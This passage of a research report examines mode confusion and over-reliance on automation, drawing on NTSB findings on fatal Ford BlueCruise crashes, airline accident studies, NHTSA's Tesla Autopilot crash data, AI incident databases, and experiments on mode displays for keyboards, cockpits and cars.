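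The car also reminded the driver to watch the road. It sounded a chime and showed a warning 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds he looked three times at the central screen, which he was using to find a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

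The NTSB concluded that the driver understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limitations were, and that he had become complacent. The evidence supports fairly well that he understood the mode and his duty to watch the road, but it is weaker on whether he understood the limitations. The agency inferred his knowledge from his having bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and from what he told Ford roughly two weeks after the crash. By then he had discussed the crash on an online forum, so he could have learned some of this after the crash.

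### A limit that neither icon showed

Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have previously detected that vehicle moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing on a fast road is dangerous. The driver could not have learned of this limitation from the owner's manual, which warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

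In effect, BlueCruise has a further mode that no icon distinguishes. At 64 mph the car may brake for a stopped vehicle if it recognises one, but at 66 mph its cruise control will not. A separate emergency braking system still operates at that speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this system to react to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. A driver who had often seen the car stop behind queues on slower roads could reasonably but wrongly expect it to do the same on a highway. That driver can name the mode but is still confused under the definition of mode confusion that includes being wrong about what a mode does.

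WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that at the March 2026 hearing on the Ford crashes, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham was concerned that carmakers disclose the difficulty with stationary objects only in manuals that many people don't read in full. A message such as "may not brake for stopped vehicles", shown whenever the car passes 65 mph, would be a better label, but it probably would not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford driver never identified the Honda as a stopped car, so he was not waiting for BlueCruise to brake for it. The message could have helped only by giving him a reason to look up more often.

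### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped car on a highway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second stopped car. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One car had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. The Mach-E was going 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

Its data cover the changes of mode in the last two minutes:

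| Time before the crash | BlueCruise | Driver's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | Standby | Off the road |
| 1 min 47 s | Off | Off the road |
| 1 min 46 s | Standby | Off the road |
| 1 min 43 s | Hands-required | On the road |
| 1 min 26 s | Hands-free | On the road |
| 26 s | Hands-free, with an alert to look at the road | Not determined |
| 23 s | Hands-free | On the road |

The first entries in the table list the driver's gaze as "off the road" while BlueCruise was in standby, meaning that it was available but not steering. If she did look away, she may have thought that she had already switched it on, which would be mode confusion. But Ford designed the camera to monitor drivers only while BlueCruise is engaged, so "off the road" may be only a default value. The NTSB does not discuss the point. In any case, BlueCruise had been on for well over a minute and a half when the car crashed.

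She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which isn't the name of either BlueCruise mode. She evidently knew some automation was on, but the phrase doesn't show whether she distinguished the two modes or thought she had to watch the road.

A picture from the camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The car recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classed his gaze as on the windshield every time.

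The agency concluded that the driver held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. If so, she knew she was supposed to watch the road, which counts against role confusion. But people also hold phones in that position because it is convenient, and the agency could not examine the phone or interview her. It estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. That could explain much of her failure to react, even if she had no false belief about the car. The crash is therefore poor evidence for or against mode labels.

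The NTSB is also inconsistent about how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise. It writes that it obtained no information to determine this, but later concludes that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash. It has some grounds for that conclusion about the San Antonio crash, but almost none about the Philadelphia crash.

### Stronger alerts

When alerted to hold the wheel, the San Antonio driver did so within two seconds. When alerted to watch the road, he must have looked up, since that was the only way to end the alert, but he soon looked away again. Watching the road is a continuous task, whereas taking hold of the wheel is a single act, so an alert that gets a driver to look up may have little effect ten seconds later.

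Ford's timer made this worse because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted the five-second count. A driver could in principle look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 without ever getting an alert. At 74.7 mph, the car travels about 525 feet in that time.

Euro NCAP's stricter criteria call for an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, and for another kind of alert when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Some of that time falls outside the period, because the look that triggered the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least five seconds earlier. The rest still adds up to at least 10 seconds, so a system that counted his glances this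 way might well have warned him again.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its system count accumulated glances and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. Shepardson reported that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that NHTSA then had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

The agency does not expect warnings to be enough and considers directives to drivers of limited use. It prefers designs that keep people involved, such as automation that shares the steering with the driver. BlueCruise allows small steering corrections without switching off, but neither driver was making any before the crash. Passengers in a driverless robotaxi have no driving task to neglect, but its remote staff can still be wrong about what the car is handling and what it has left to them.

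### Why a driver's belief is hard to prove

The NTSB describes over-reliance as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. Investigators can establish over-reliance from the driver's behaviour alone. If a driver had a clear view of an obstacle for 12 seconds and did nothing, investigators can find that the driver was not monitoring, whatever the driver believed. Mode confusion is a belief, so investigators need evidence of what the driver believed, and each of their usual sources has gaps.

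Vehicle logs can establish which mode was on, but in the Ford crashes neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined that BlueCruise was engaged without Ford's help. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded the status of the automation saved nothing about the crash. In Philadelphia, it saved only the last two seconds before impact. An investigator of mode confusion would also want to know whether the driver commanded a change or the car made it by itself, but the transmitted data behind the Philadelphia timeline do not show this.

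Sometimes investigators have to deduce even the mode. Ford offers a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but the car does not record whether it is on. The NTSB reasoned that it must have been off in Philadelphia. The driver could have set it to exceed the limit by at most 20 mph, which gives

45 + 20 = 65 mph,

and the car was doing 72. This assumes that the car's camera had read the signs in the work zone. The car's map still gave the old limit of 55. If the camera had missed the signs, the ceiling would have been 75 mph and the function could have been on. The agency thought this unlikely because the signs were clearly visible.

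**Driver cameras** record where the driver's eyes point, but not what the driver notices, let alone believes. The raw glance data were far more informative than the rating from Ford's software, which classed both drivers as attentive in the five seconds before they crashed. The software's confidence was medium to high for the man, who was looking mostly at a screen, and high for the woman, who was probably looking at a phone.

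Interviews are the only direct source on what a driver thought the car was doing, and investigators often can't get them. The Williston driver died. The San Antonio driver declined through his lawyer to talk to the NTSB, which had to rely on a police video and Ford's notes of a conversation with him. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and WDBO reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending. A driver facing such a charge has good reason not to discuss what she believed.

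Drivers who do talk may misremember or protect themselves. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road and did not recall any alerts, although the car had recorded two in the last half-minute. He may have been sincere, since a driver who silences a chime by glancing up may not remember it, particularly after a violent crash. A driver's statement about which mode was on deserves the same caution as one about attention, and police can check it only if the log has survived.

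Even with a clear log, it can be hard to tell what a driver believed. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reports that the NTSB's early findings agreed with those of local police. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the driver assistance. The driver may have meant to brake, may have meant to speed up, or may not have known that the pedal overrides the automation. Only the last would be mode confusion, and it would not be over-reliance.

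Better records would narrow the possibilities. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to record when the automation was available, when it was on, when a driver tried to switch it on and could not, and what alerts it gave. Records of the failed attempts could be especially useful. If a driver pressed the button, the automation stayed off, and the driver then let go of the wheel, the log would come close to proving that the driver wrongly believed the automation was on.

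The European Union requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In the United States, NHTSA planned to propose adding data on partial automation to the required crash records, but dropped the plan in 2025.

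## What share of over-reliance accidents is put down to mode confusion

We found no primary source that gives the share of over-reliance accidents attributed to mode confusion, in either process control or automated driving, although one may exist. To measure it, someone would have to collect a representative sample of over-reliance accidents, establish what the people involved believed about the mode, and count the accidents in which they were wrong.

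Process control has no figure for this share, or even a close substitute, because the French ministry that analysed 325 plant accidents had no category for mode confusion. For cars, the NTSB has found over-reliance in every Level 2 crash it investigated, but it has not counted how many of those drivers were wrong about which mode the car was in. The closest figures come from airline accidents, Tesla crashes and databases of AI incidents, and each measures something different.

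### Wrong mode selections in airline accidents

The best-documented figure is 27%, from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group consisted of officials, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, and reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. It reviewed the official reports on 26 accidents and recorded which errors the investigators had identified. It recorded a "mode selection error" in seven of the 26.

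In an appendix to the same report, however, the group writes that investigators identified only two mode selection errors in the 26 accidents, which would be about 8%. It describes one as a misunderstanding of how the aircraft reacts to a vertical navigation mode during a descent, and the other as a lack of knowledge about the autopilot and manual inputs. These may be two kinds of error that seven accidents shared, but the wording suggests two individual errors, and the group does not explain why the numbers differ.

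Neither number is a count of mode confusion. A pilot can select the wrong mode through a slip of the hand, as when one turned the altimeter knob instead of the altitude selector. Mode confusion can also arise when the automation changes mode by itself, which airlines told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group was common. The group adds that accident investigators may not have the data to identify mode selection errors.

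The group also found overconfidence in automation in about 27% of the accidents, the same share as mode selection errors. An accident can fall into both categories, and the group does not report how many did. The seven accidents with a mode selection error could be the same seven that involved overconfident pilots, or entirely different ones. The share of overconfidence accidents that involved a wrong mode selection could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%, or from 0 to 29% if only two accidents involved a wrong selection.

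Overconfidence is also only one possible measure of over-reliance. The group found that reliance on automation had reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation in 15 of the accidents (58%). Counting those as the over-reliance accidents would more than double the denominator.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group warns that its percentages do not show how common anything is in accidents generally. It chose accidents that involved the control of the flight path or the aircraft's energy, and left out others, such as runway incursions. With only 26 accidents, seven cases would be compatible with a true share of about 14% to 46%, even if the sample were random.

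An earlier FAA report, from 1996, gave a much lower figure for something closer to mode confusion. According to Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, it identified a lack of mode awareness as a factor in 6% of the accident and incident reports it covered, and incorrect settings in 28%. The FAA team had expected more than 6%, and suggested that people have difficulty reporting something they were not aware of. Some cases of poor mode awareness may also have been counted as incorrect settings, since a pilot can enter a number while in the wrong mode. The rise from 6% in 1996 to 27% in 2013 is not evidence that mode confusion became more common, because the two reports used different categories and different material.

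Gawron also lists 26 accidents and incidents that involved automation, but any count of causes drawn from the list depends heavily on what analysts chose to write down. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault. A light force on the control wheel disengaged altitude hold, the crew did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed. They were apparently relying on the autopilot to hold altitude after it had stopped doing so, which is over-reliance through mode confusion. Yet neither term appears in the entry for this accident, and "over-reliance" appears only in the entry for a 1984 accident at New York.

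The same list includes two incidents that resemble the Strasbourg crash. In 1988 an Airbus A320 that was in vertical speed mode by mistake almost landed three miles short of Gatwick. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude. Of the three events, a count of crashes includes only Strasbourg, so whether mode confusion appears in accident statistics depends partly on the terrain below the aircraft.

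### The claim about half of airplane crashes

A much higher figure appears in a conference announcement from IDTechEx, a company that runs technology events, for a talk on self-driving cars by a Volkswagen research laboratory. According to the announcement, mode confusion "is said to be involved in 50% of airplane crashes" and is even more critical in cars, because drivers have less training and less time to react.

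The announcement doesn't cite a source for the 50%, and its origin is unknown. The announcement also doesn't specify which crashes the number covers or what "involved" means. Several percentages in the 2013 FAA report are close to half. For example, the automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way in about 46% of the accidents, and pilots were "out of the loop" in 54%. Someone may have turned a figure like these into a claim about mode confusion, but there is no evidence of this.

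The claim is also implausible as it stands. The FAA's working group selected accidents in which control of the flight path mattered, and still found wrong mode selections in at most 27%. Investigators may have missed some, so the true figure for those accidents could be higher. But "airplane crashes" also include engine failures, runway collisions and accidents in light aircraft that have no autopilot. For the 50% to be right, mode confusion would have to be more common among all crashes than mode selection errors were in a sample where they were especially likely to appear. Without a source, the 50% should not be used as evidence in an argument about cars.

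### Teslas whose drivers switched off the steering

The closest figure for driving comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which covered 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. In the closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the agency sets aside 489 of them and sorts the other 467 into three types. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the full breakdown:

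| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the steering inadvertently | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
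| Set aside: the car was using FSD Beta, a more capable Tesla system then on trial | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **956** | **29** |

The 111 crashes in the third row look most like mode confusion. As in the Tesla example that Janssen and colleagues used, a driver who turns the wheel hard enough switches off Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, but leaves cruise control on. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

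These crashes account for 111 of the 467 that the agency sorted into types, or about 24%. That percentage is not the share of over-reliance accidents caused by mode confusion.

Nobody established what the 111 drivers believed. NHTSA writes that the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched off Autosteer, and the two words describe different situations. A driver who nudges the wheel by accident may notice at once that the steering is off and still have too little time to react. For 56 of the 111 crashes, the agency relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, and on video and data logs where it could get them. It named drivers' disengagement, combined with the design of Autopilot, as the key contributor. The closing summary mentions mode confusion only once, where NHTSA describes Tesla's recall, which was meant to make warnings more effective and "to reduce mode confusion". Tesla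 evidently considered mode confusion a problem, but neither document contains a count of it.

Mode confusion may also be present among the 211 frontal crashes, where the signs of over-reliance are strong. NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of them, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. In 82% of 135 incidents, drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The agency describes a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Some of these drivers may therefore have been confused about their own role, which counts as mode confusion under the broad definition. If all 211 were, the share would rise to 322 / 467, or 69%. The data are not enough to determine how many were.

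The denominator is uncertain too. Over-reliance may have played no part in some of the 145 crashes on slippery roads, since these cars generally left their lane almost immediately after losing their grip. Then there are the 131 crashes with too little information. Treating these groups differently changes the result a good deal:

| Crashes with inadvertent override | Crashes used as the denominator | Result |
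|---|---|---|
| 111 | All 956 | 12% |
| 111 | 598: the three types, plus the 131 unclear crashes | 19% |
| 111 | 467: the three types | 24% |
| 111 | 322: the three types without the slippery roads | 34% |
| 242, if all 131 unclear crashes were overrides | 598: the three types, plus the 131 unclear crashes | 40% |

If only fatal crashes count, the result is zero, because all 13 fatal crashes among the three types were frontal.

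The set of reported crashes is incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla's cars largely report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police. If cars that drift off the road hit things less hard than cars that run into a lorry, the 24% is too low even for Teslas. The share may also differ for other makes. The systems of other makers that NHTSA tested did not switch off when the driver steered. They paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically, so their drivers could not steer and then wrongly assume that it would resume.

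### Counts of AI incidents

Databases of AI incidents contain far more cases than any accident investigation. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure between people and AI agents. None is called mode confusion. The nearest is "limited visibility", in which users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do, and it applies to 38 incidents, or about 5%.

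Mode confusion is missing from Wang and colleagues' categories because it is a false belief, and they coded only what anyone could observe in the source reports, without inferring what people intended or believed. This rule makes the coding more reliable, and two coders working separately agreed well (their kappa, a measure of agreement explained below, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure). Cases of mode confusion are probably scattered over several types. For instance, the largest type, "boundary violation" (261 incidents), includes incidents in which users could not tell what an agent was able to access. The study uses the fatal Tesla crash at Williston, which the NTSB attributed partly to over-reliance, as an example of unhealthy dependency.

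One incident can also belong to several types, so the percentages can't be read as shares of a whole. The five types that concern failures during an interaction add up to 692 assignments, almost as many as there are incidents, and there are seven more types. Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that sample is typical, they missed about 230 incidents. They state that their counts describe what people reported, not how common each failure is.

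Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, counted over-reliance itself. They gave three language models the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents and asked whether it involved over-reliance on AI. An incident counted only if all three models answered yes, which happened for 147, or 11%. One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The published rates imply these counts:

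| | Researcher: over-reliance | Researcher: no over-reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models: over-reliance** | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| **Models: no over-reliance** | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| **Total** | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The models and the researcher agreed on 78 of the 100 incidents. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If both had said yes at random 37% of the time, they would have agreed in 0.37² + 0.63² = 0.534 of the cases. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

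(0.78 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.528.

Ibrahim and colleagues call a kappa of 0.528 moderate agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They consider it good enough for describing trends but recommend more checking before comparing rates between categories.

The models' errors affect the total more than one would expect from the kappa. The researcher judged that 11 of the 63 sampled incidents the models had rejected did involve over-reliance. If the sample's error rates hold for the whole database, the models missed about 208 of the 1,192 incidents they rejected and were right about roughly 103 of the 147 they accepted. The total would then be about 311 incidents, or 23% of the database instead of 11%. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgment and on a sample that is described inconsistently. Ibrahim and colleagues write that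 they drew half of the 100 incidents from those the models had labelled as over-reliance, but their table puts that share at 37%.

So even the number of over-reliance incidents is uncertain by a factor of about two, although over-reliance is a behaviour that the researchers had defined in advance. Counting mode confusion would require information about what people believed, which short incident descriptions seldom include. The two studies also cannot be combined to calculate a share, because neither recorded both over-reliance and mode confusion for the same incidents.

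### One hundred invented accidents

Suppose investigators study 100 accidents involving over-reliance. They sort the accidents by what the person believed and note how often they found no other important cause. The numbers are invented.

| What the person believed | Accidents | No other important cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about which mode was active | 10 | 4 |
| Right about the mode, wrong about what it does | 5 | 1 |
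| Right about both, wrong about their own duty | 20 | 5 |
| Right about all three | 25 | Not applicable |
| Unknown | 40 | Not applicable |

The share of accidents that involve mode confusion now depends on who does the counting:

| What counts as mode confusion | Only cause, out of 100 | Any contribution, out of 100 | Any contribution, out of the 60 known cases | Any contribution, if all unknown cases count |
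|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the active mode (narrow definition) | 4% | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Also wrong about what the mode does | 5% | 15% | 25% | 55% |
| Also wrong about the duty (broad definition) | 10% | 35% | 58% | 75% |

The same 100 accidents can give any figure from 4% to 75%, so a safety campaigner and a manufacturer could quote opposite ends of the table and both be arithmetically correct.

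The unknown cases have the largest effect. With k confirmed cases, u unknown ones and N accidents in all, the share is

(k + p × u) / N,

where p is the proportion of unknown cases that really involved mode confusion. Under the narrow definition, if a quarter of the unknown cases did, the share is (10 + 0.25 × 40) / 100, or 20%.

Analysts often leave out the unknown cases, which gives the 17% in the table. This assumes that the unknown cases resemble the known ones, but mode confusion may be more common among the unknown cases, because a camera can record a phone in a driver's hand but not a false belief. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a surviving driver who faces blame may prefer to say that the car's display was confusing, and an investigator with no other evidence may accept that.

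The share depends almost as much on whether an analyst counts only accidents caused by mode confusion alone or any accident to which it contributed. Serious accidents rarely have one cause. The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Asiana crash, which Gawron quotes, includes the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, mismanagement of the descent, inadequate monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. That crash would count only if contributing causes are included.

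Finally, the investigators might disagree about which accidents count as over-reliance. Some would call it misuse instead when a driver knows the mode and the duty but picks up a phone anyway. If they removed 20 of the 25 such accidents, the narrow share would rise from 10% (10 of 100) to 12.5% (10 of 80), even though the number of accidents put down to mode confusion had not changed.

### Data that would settle the figure

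A credible figure would need a rule, fixed in advance, for which accidents to include, such as every Level 2 crash in one country in which an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. Regulators would then need the data from those cars. The records that the NTSB wants from new Level 2 cars would supply much of this, but they should also show whether the driver or the car made the last mode change, and what the display showed at the time. Many process plants already log mode changes in their control systems, so they mostly lack data on the operator.

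Investigators would have to establish the belief separately, and soon after the accident. Before showing anyone the log, they could ask everyone involved three questions: which mode did you think was on, what did you expect it to do, and what did you think you still had to do yourself? The answers correspond to the first three rows of the table of beliefs above, so readers could apply whichever definition they prefer. Two people should classify each accident independently, with a separate category for unknown cases, and publish how well they agreed.

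The sample would have to be larger than those that crash investigators usually have. To measure a share of about 20% to within 5 percentage points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, they would need

0.2 × 0.8 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246

accidents in which they knew what the person believed. If the belief remained unknown in 40% of cases, they would have to investigate about 410.

NHTSA may get partial evidence sooner, because when it closed the Autopilot investigation it opened another to check whether Tesla's recall had worked. If the recall reduced mode confusion, crashes after an inadvertent override should have become rarer per mile driven on Autopilot. But Tesla also strengthened its warnings in the same recall, and more attentive drivers would have fewer such crashes too, so NHTSA could not tell from a fall which change had helped.

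Even a correct share would not show how many accidents mode confusion causes, because some confused people would have had an accident anyway. Suppose that 20 of 100 over-reliance accidents involve mode confusion, and that drivers are also confused on 10% of comparable trips. The 80 accidents without confusion come from the other 90% of trips. At that rate, the 10% of trips with confusion would have produced about 9 accidents, but they produced 20. Mode confusion therefore accounts for about 11 of the 100 accidents, if confused drivers are otherwise like the rest. If drivers were confused on 20% of trips, mode confusion would account for none. Researchers could estimate the rate on ordinary trips by asking drivers at random moments which mode they think is on and comparing their answers with the car's log.

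## Experiments on displays that show the mode

A mode label can prevent over-reliance only if the person notices it, understands it and acts on it. A plant operator may not see that a controller reads MAN, may see it but not realise that they now have to control the tank's level, or may realise this but not adjust the valve in time. Experiments can distinguish these failures better than accident reports, because researchers can change the display, stop the task and ask people what they believe.

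Researchers have seldom measured all three. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) analysed 103 papers published since 2011 (42 on cars, 45 on aircraft and 16 on robots). They concluded that there was no direct way to measure whether someone knows the current mode. Researchers used substitutes such as questionnaires about general situation awareness, observations of what people did after a mode change, eye tracking, and usability ratings of the display. Usability ratings may not detect mode confusion, since a driver can like a display and still misread it.

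Some researchers studying Level 3 cars measured mode awareness by how long drivers took to take over. But a takeover request tells the driver what to do, so a quick response doesn't prove that the driver knew the mode a minute earlier.

### Sounds, colours and a foot pedal

The most direct evidence that feedback reduces mode errors comes from keyboard use. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) describes an experiment from 1986 in which Andrew Monk gave each keystroke a sound that depended on the mode. The sounds reduced mode errors by a third. Monk argued that sound works well for this because users don't always look at the display.

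This result has a serious limitation for over-reliance. The sound played only when users pressed a key, which might already be the wrong one, so someone whose mistake is to do nothing would never hear it.

Sellen and colleagues compared feedback that people see with feedback that they feel. They recruited 12 experts in vi, a text editor with a reputation for causing mode errors, and 12 people who had never used it. The participants moved through a text and inserted a word after each of 75 capitalised words, so they had to keep switching between a mode for moving the cursor and a mode for typing. Every three to six seconds, a second computer beeped and showed a number. The participants had to click on the number, then return to the editor and work out which mode it was in.

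The participants changed mode either with two keys or with a foot pedal, which they held down while typing and released to move the cursor. With each method, the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in typing mode. Everyone worked under all four combinations.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors by more than chance would explain. The pedal accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in the number of errors and the colour for 4 to 5%. The ranges come from two ways of counting, because experts often pressed the Escape key an extra time to make sure of the mode, and it is debatable whether that is an error. The percentages indicate that the pedal mattered about three times as much as the colour, but not how much either one reduced errors. Scores also varied for other reasons, such as differences between people.

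A screen that turns entirely pink is far more conspicuous than a symbol on a dashboard, so its modest effect is discouraging for purely visual labels. The colour also did not shorten the time people took to resume editing after an interruption, which Sellen and colleagues used as a measure of confusion, whereas the pedal did. The experts gained nothing from adding the colour to the pedal, although nearly all of them could touch-type and often looked at the screen. Sellen and colleagues suggest that they looked at it without checking the mode.

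In another experiment with 15 experts, Sellen and colleagues tested whether the pedal worked because people used a foot or because they had to keep it pressed to stay in the mode. They added a latching pedal, which people pressed once to start typing and again to stop. Under the stricter way of counting errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard, while the held pedal produced fewer errors than either. The held pedal's speed advantage in returning to editing was about as large as before, but people varied more, so it could have been due to chance. The held pedal also caused its own kind of slip, slightly more than one per person, in which a keystroke came a fraction of a second too early or too late.

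Sellen and colleagues describe several ways in which feedback can differ. Applied to the examples here, their distinctions give this comparison:

| | Dashboard symbol | Monk's keystroke sounds | Held foot pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sense** | Sight | Hearing | Touch and muscle tension |
| **Available before the person acts** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Lasts as long as the mode** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Easy to ignore** | Yes | No | No |
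| **Who keeps the mode going** | The system | The system | The person |

A plant could apply the held-pedal principle to temporary modes. If the forgetful technician in the invented tank example had needed to hold a button to keep the level controller in manual, the controller would have returned to automatic when the technician let go at the end of the check. The principle doesn't work for a mode that has to last a whole shift. Even in an experiment of about an hour, some participants expected their foot to tire eventually.

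### Whether pilots look at the label

Experiments with pilots are more relevant to over-reliance, because an autopilot keeps flying while the pilot does nothing. In 2007 Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported on 20 experienced airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour while the researchers tracked their eye movements. The flight included several events designed to challenge how they handled the automation. The pilots monitored basic flight data much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice one that had changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

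*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this work as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding. A pilot can also know something without having looked at it, for example because the other pilot said it aloud, so eye tracking can either overstate or understate mode awareness. Björklund and colleagues (2006) combined eye tracking with a study of call-outs in two-pilot crews, and Plum and Shi cite them when arguing for the use of several measures.

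Rosenkrans reports that pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes, which is still the best available figure for how often pilots notice them. In Pizziol and colleagues' study, light-aircraft pilots did much worse when the autopilot began an unexpected climb.

A signal to a sense other than sight can help people notice mode changes. Sklar and Sarter (1999) gave pilots in a simulator a vibration on the wrist whenever the automation changed mode unexpectedly. The pilots detected more of these changes, and responded faster, than when only the visual display changed. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. This makes touch attractive for cockpits and cars, where people's eyes are already busy. But a simple vibration signals only that something has changed, so the pilot still has to read the label to find out which mode is active.

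Later studies collected by Dönmez Özkan and colleagues show more mixed results for non-visual signals. Vibration can be effective but can also become annoying, and in one driving study, steering-wheel vibration made drivers respond worse. Pilots in another study rejected sound as the main way to convey information. A driving study found that a sound combined with a dashboard symbol did not communicate the mode efficiently. In a cockpit that already has many screens and alarms, any added signal can distract from the others. Mode-change alerts probably work best if designers reserve them for changes that give the person a new task.

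### Labels that describe behaviour

Once a pilot has looked at a label, its wording matters. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues quote Sebok and Wickens, who criticize the usual cockpit label as a three- or four-letter code that requires pilots to remember what the aircraft will do. HOLD on Asiana flight 214 was such a code and was easy to misunderstand.

Feary and colleagues (1998) tested a display at NASA that described the aircraft's vertical guidance by what the aircraft was doing, instead of naming the control mode. Airline pilots in three groups flew a complete simulated flight. One group used the ordinary display, the second used the ordinary display after training in the logic of vertical guidance, and the third had the same training and used the new display. Training improved the pilots' performance, and training with the new display improved it more.

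The extra gain supports the idea that a label should describe what the system does. But every pilot who used the new display had also taken the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the wording would help people without that training, such as most drivers.

Describing behaviour takes more space than showing a mode code. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found complaints in all three fields that existing displays were too simple, often because designers had made them for simpler automation and never expanded them. They also found justified fears that more detail would overload people. They suggest having software predict situations in which the person and the automation are likely to conflict, and resolve as many of these as possible automatically, so that the display only has to show explanations for the rest. This seems more realistic in a factory or a warehouse than in city traffic,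 where too many people can do something unexpected.

### Which mode drivers think is on

There is less research on mode displays for cars. Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues write in *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* that research on displays for vehicles with several automation modes is limited.

In *Mode confusion of human–machine interfaces for automated vehicles*, Eom and Lee (2022) designed two interfaces for a car with modes from Level 0 to Level 3. With the level-centred interface, the driver steps the automation up or down one level at a time. The function-centred interface has separate controls for speed and steering. *A Study on Mode Awareness of Multi-level Automated Vehicles*, by Eom, Zhong and colleagues, gives preliminary results from 12 students aged 23 to 31 who drove with both interfaces in a simulator.

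This is one of the few methods in which the experimenter asks about the mode directly. Ten times during the drive, an event such as a nearby car braking suddenly called for a response. The student pressed a button or a pedal or turned the wheel, which could change the mode. The experimenter then paused the simulation, covered the display and asked what had happened to the mode and why the student thought so, then uncovered the display and repeated the question.

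Overall, the students were wrong about the mode 10% of the time with the level-centred interface and 4% with the function-centred one. They made most of these errors when answering from memory, and very few remained once they had looked at the display.

That second answer is the closest thing here to a measurement of q, the chance that one glance corrects a false belief. For a student who has just been asked about the mode and is looking at the label, q seems close to 1. It must be much lower for an ordinary glance, because a driver who checks the speed isn't looking for the mode. The experimenter prompted the students to look for the mode, so the experiment shows that they could read the label, but not that they would have looked at it unprompted. They also only had to report the mode, which they could do correctly without knowing whether a driver may look away from the road.

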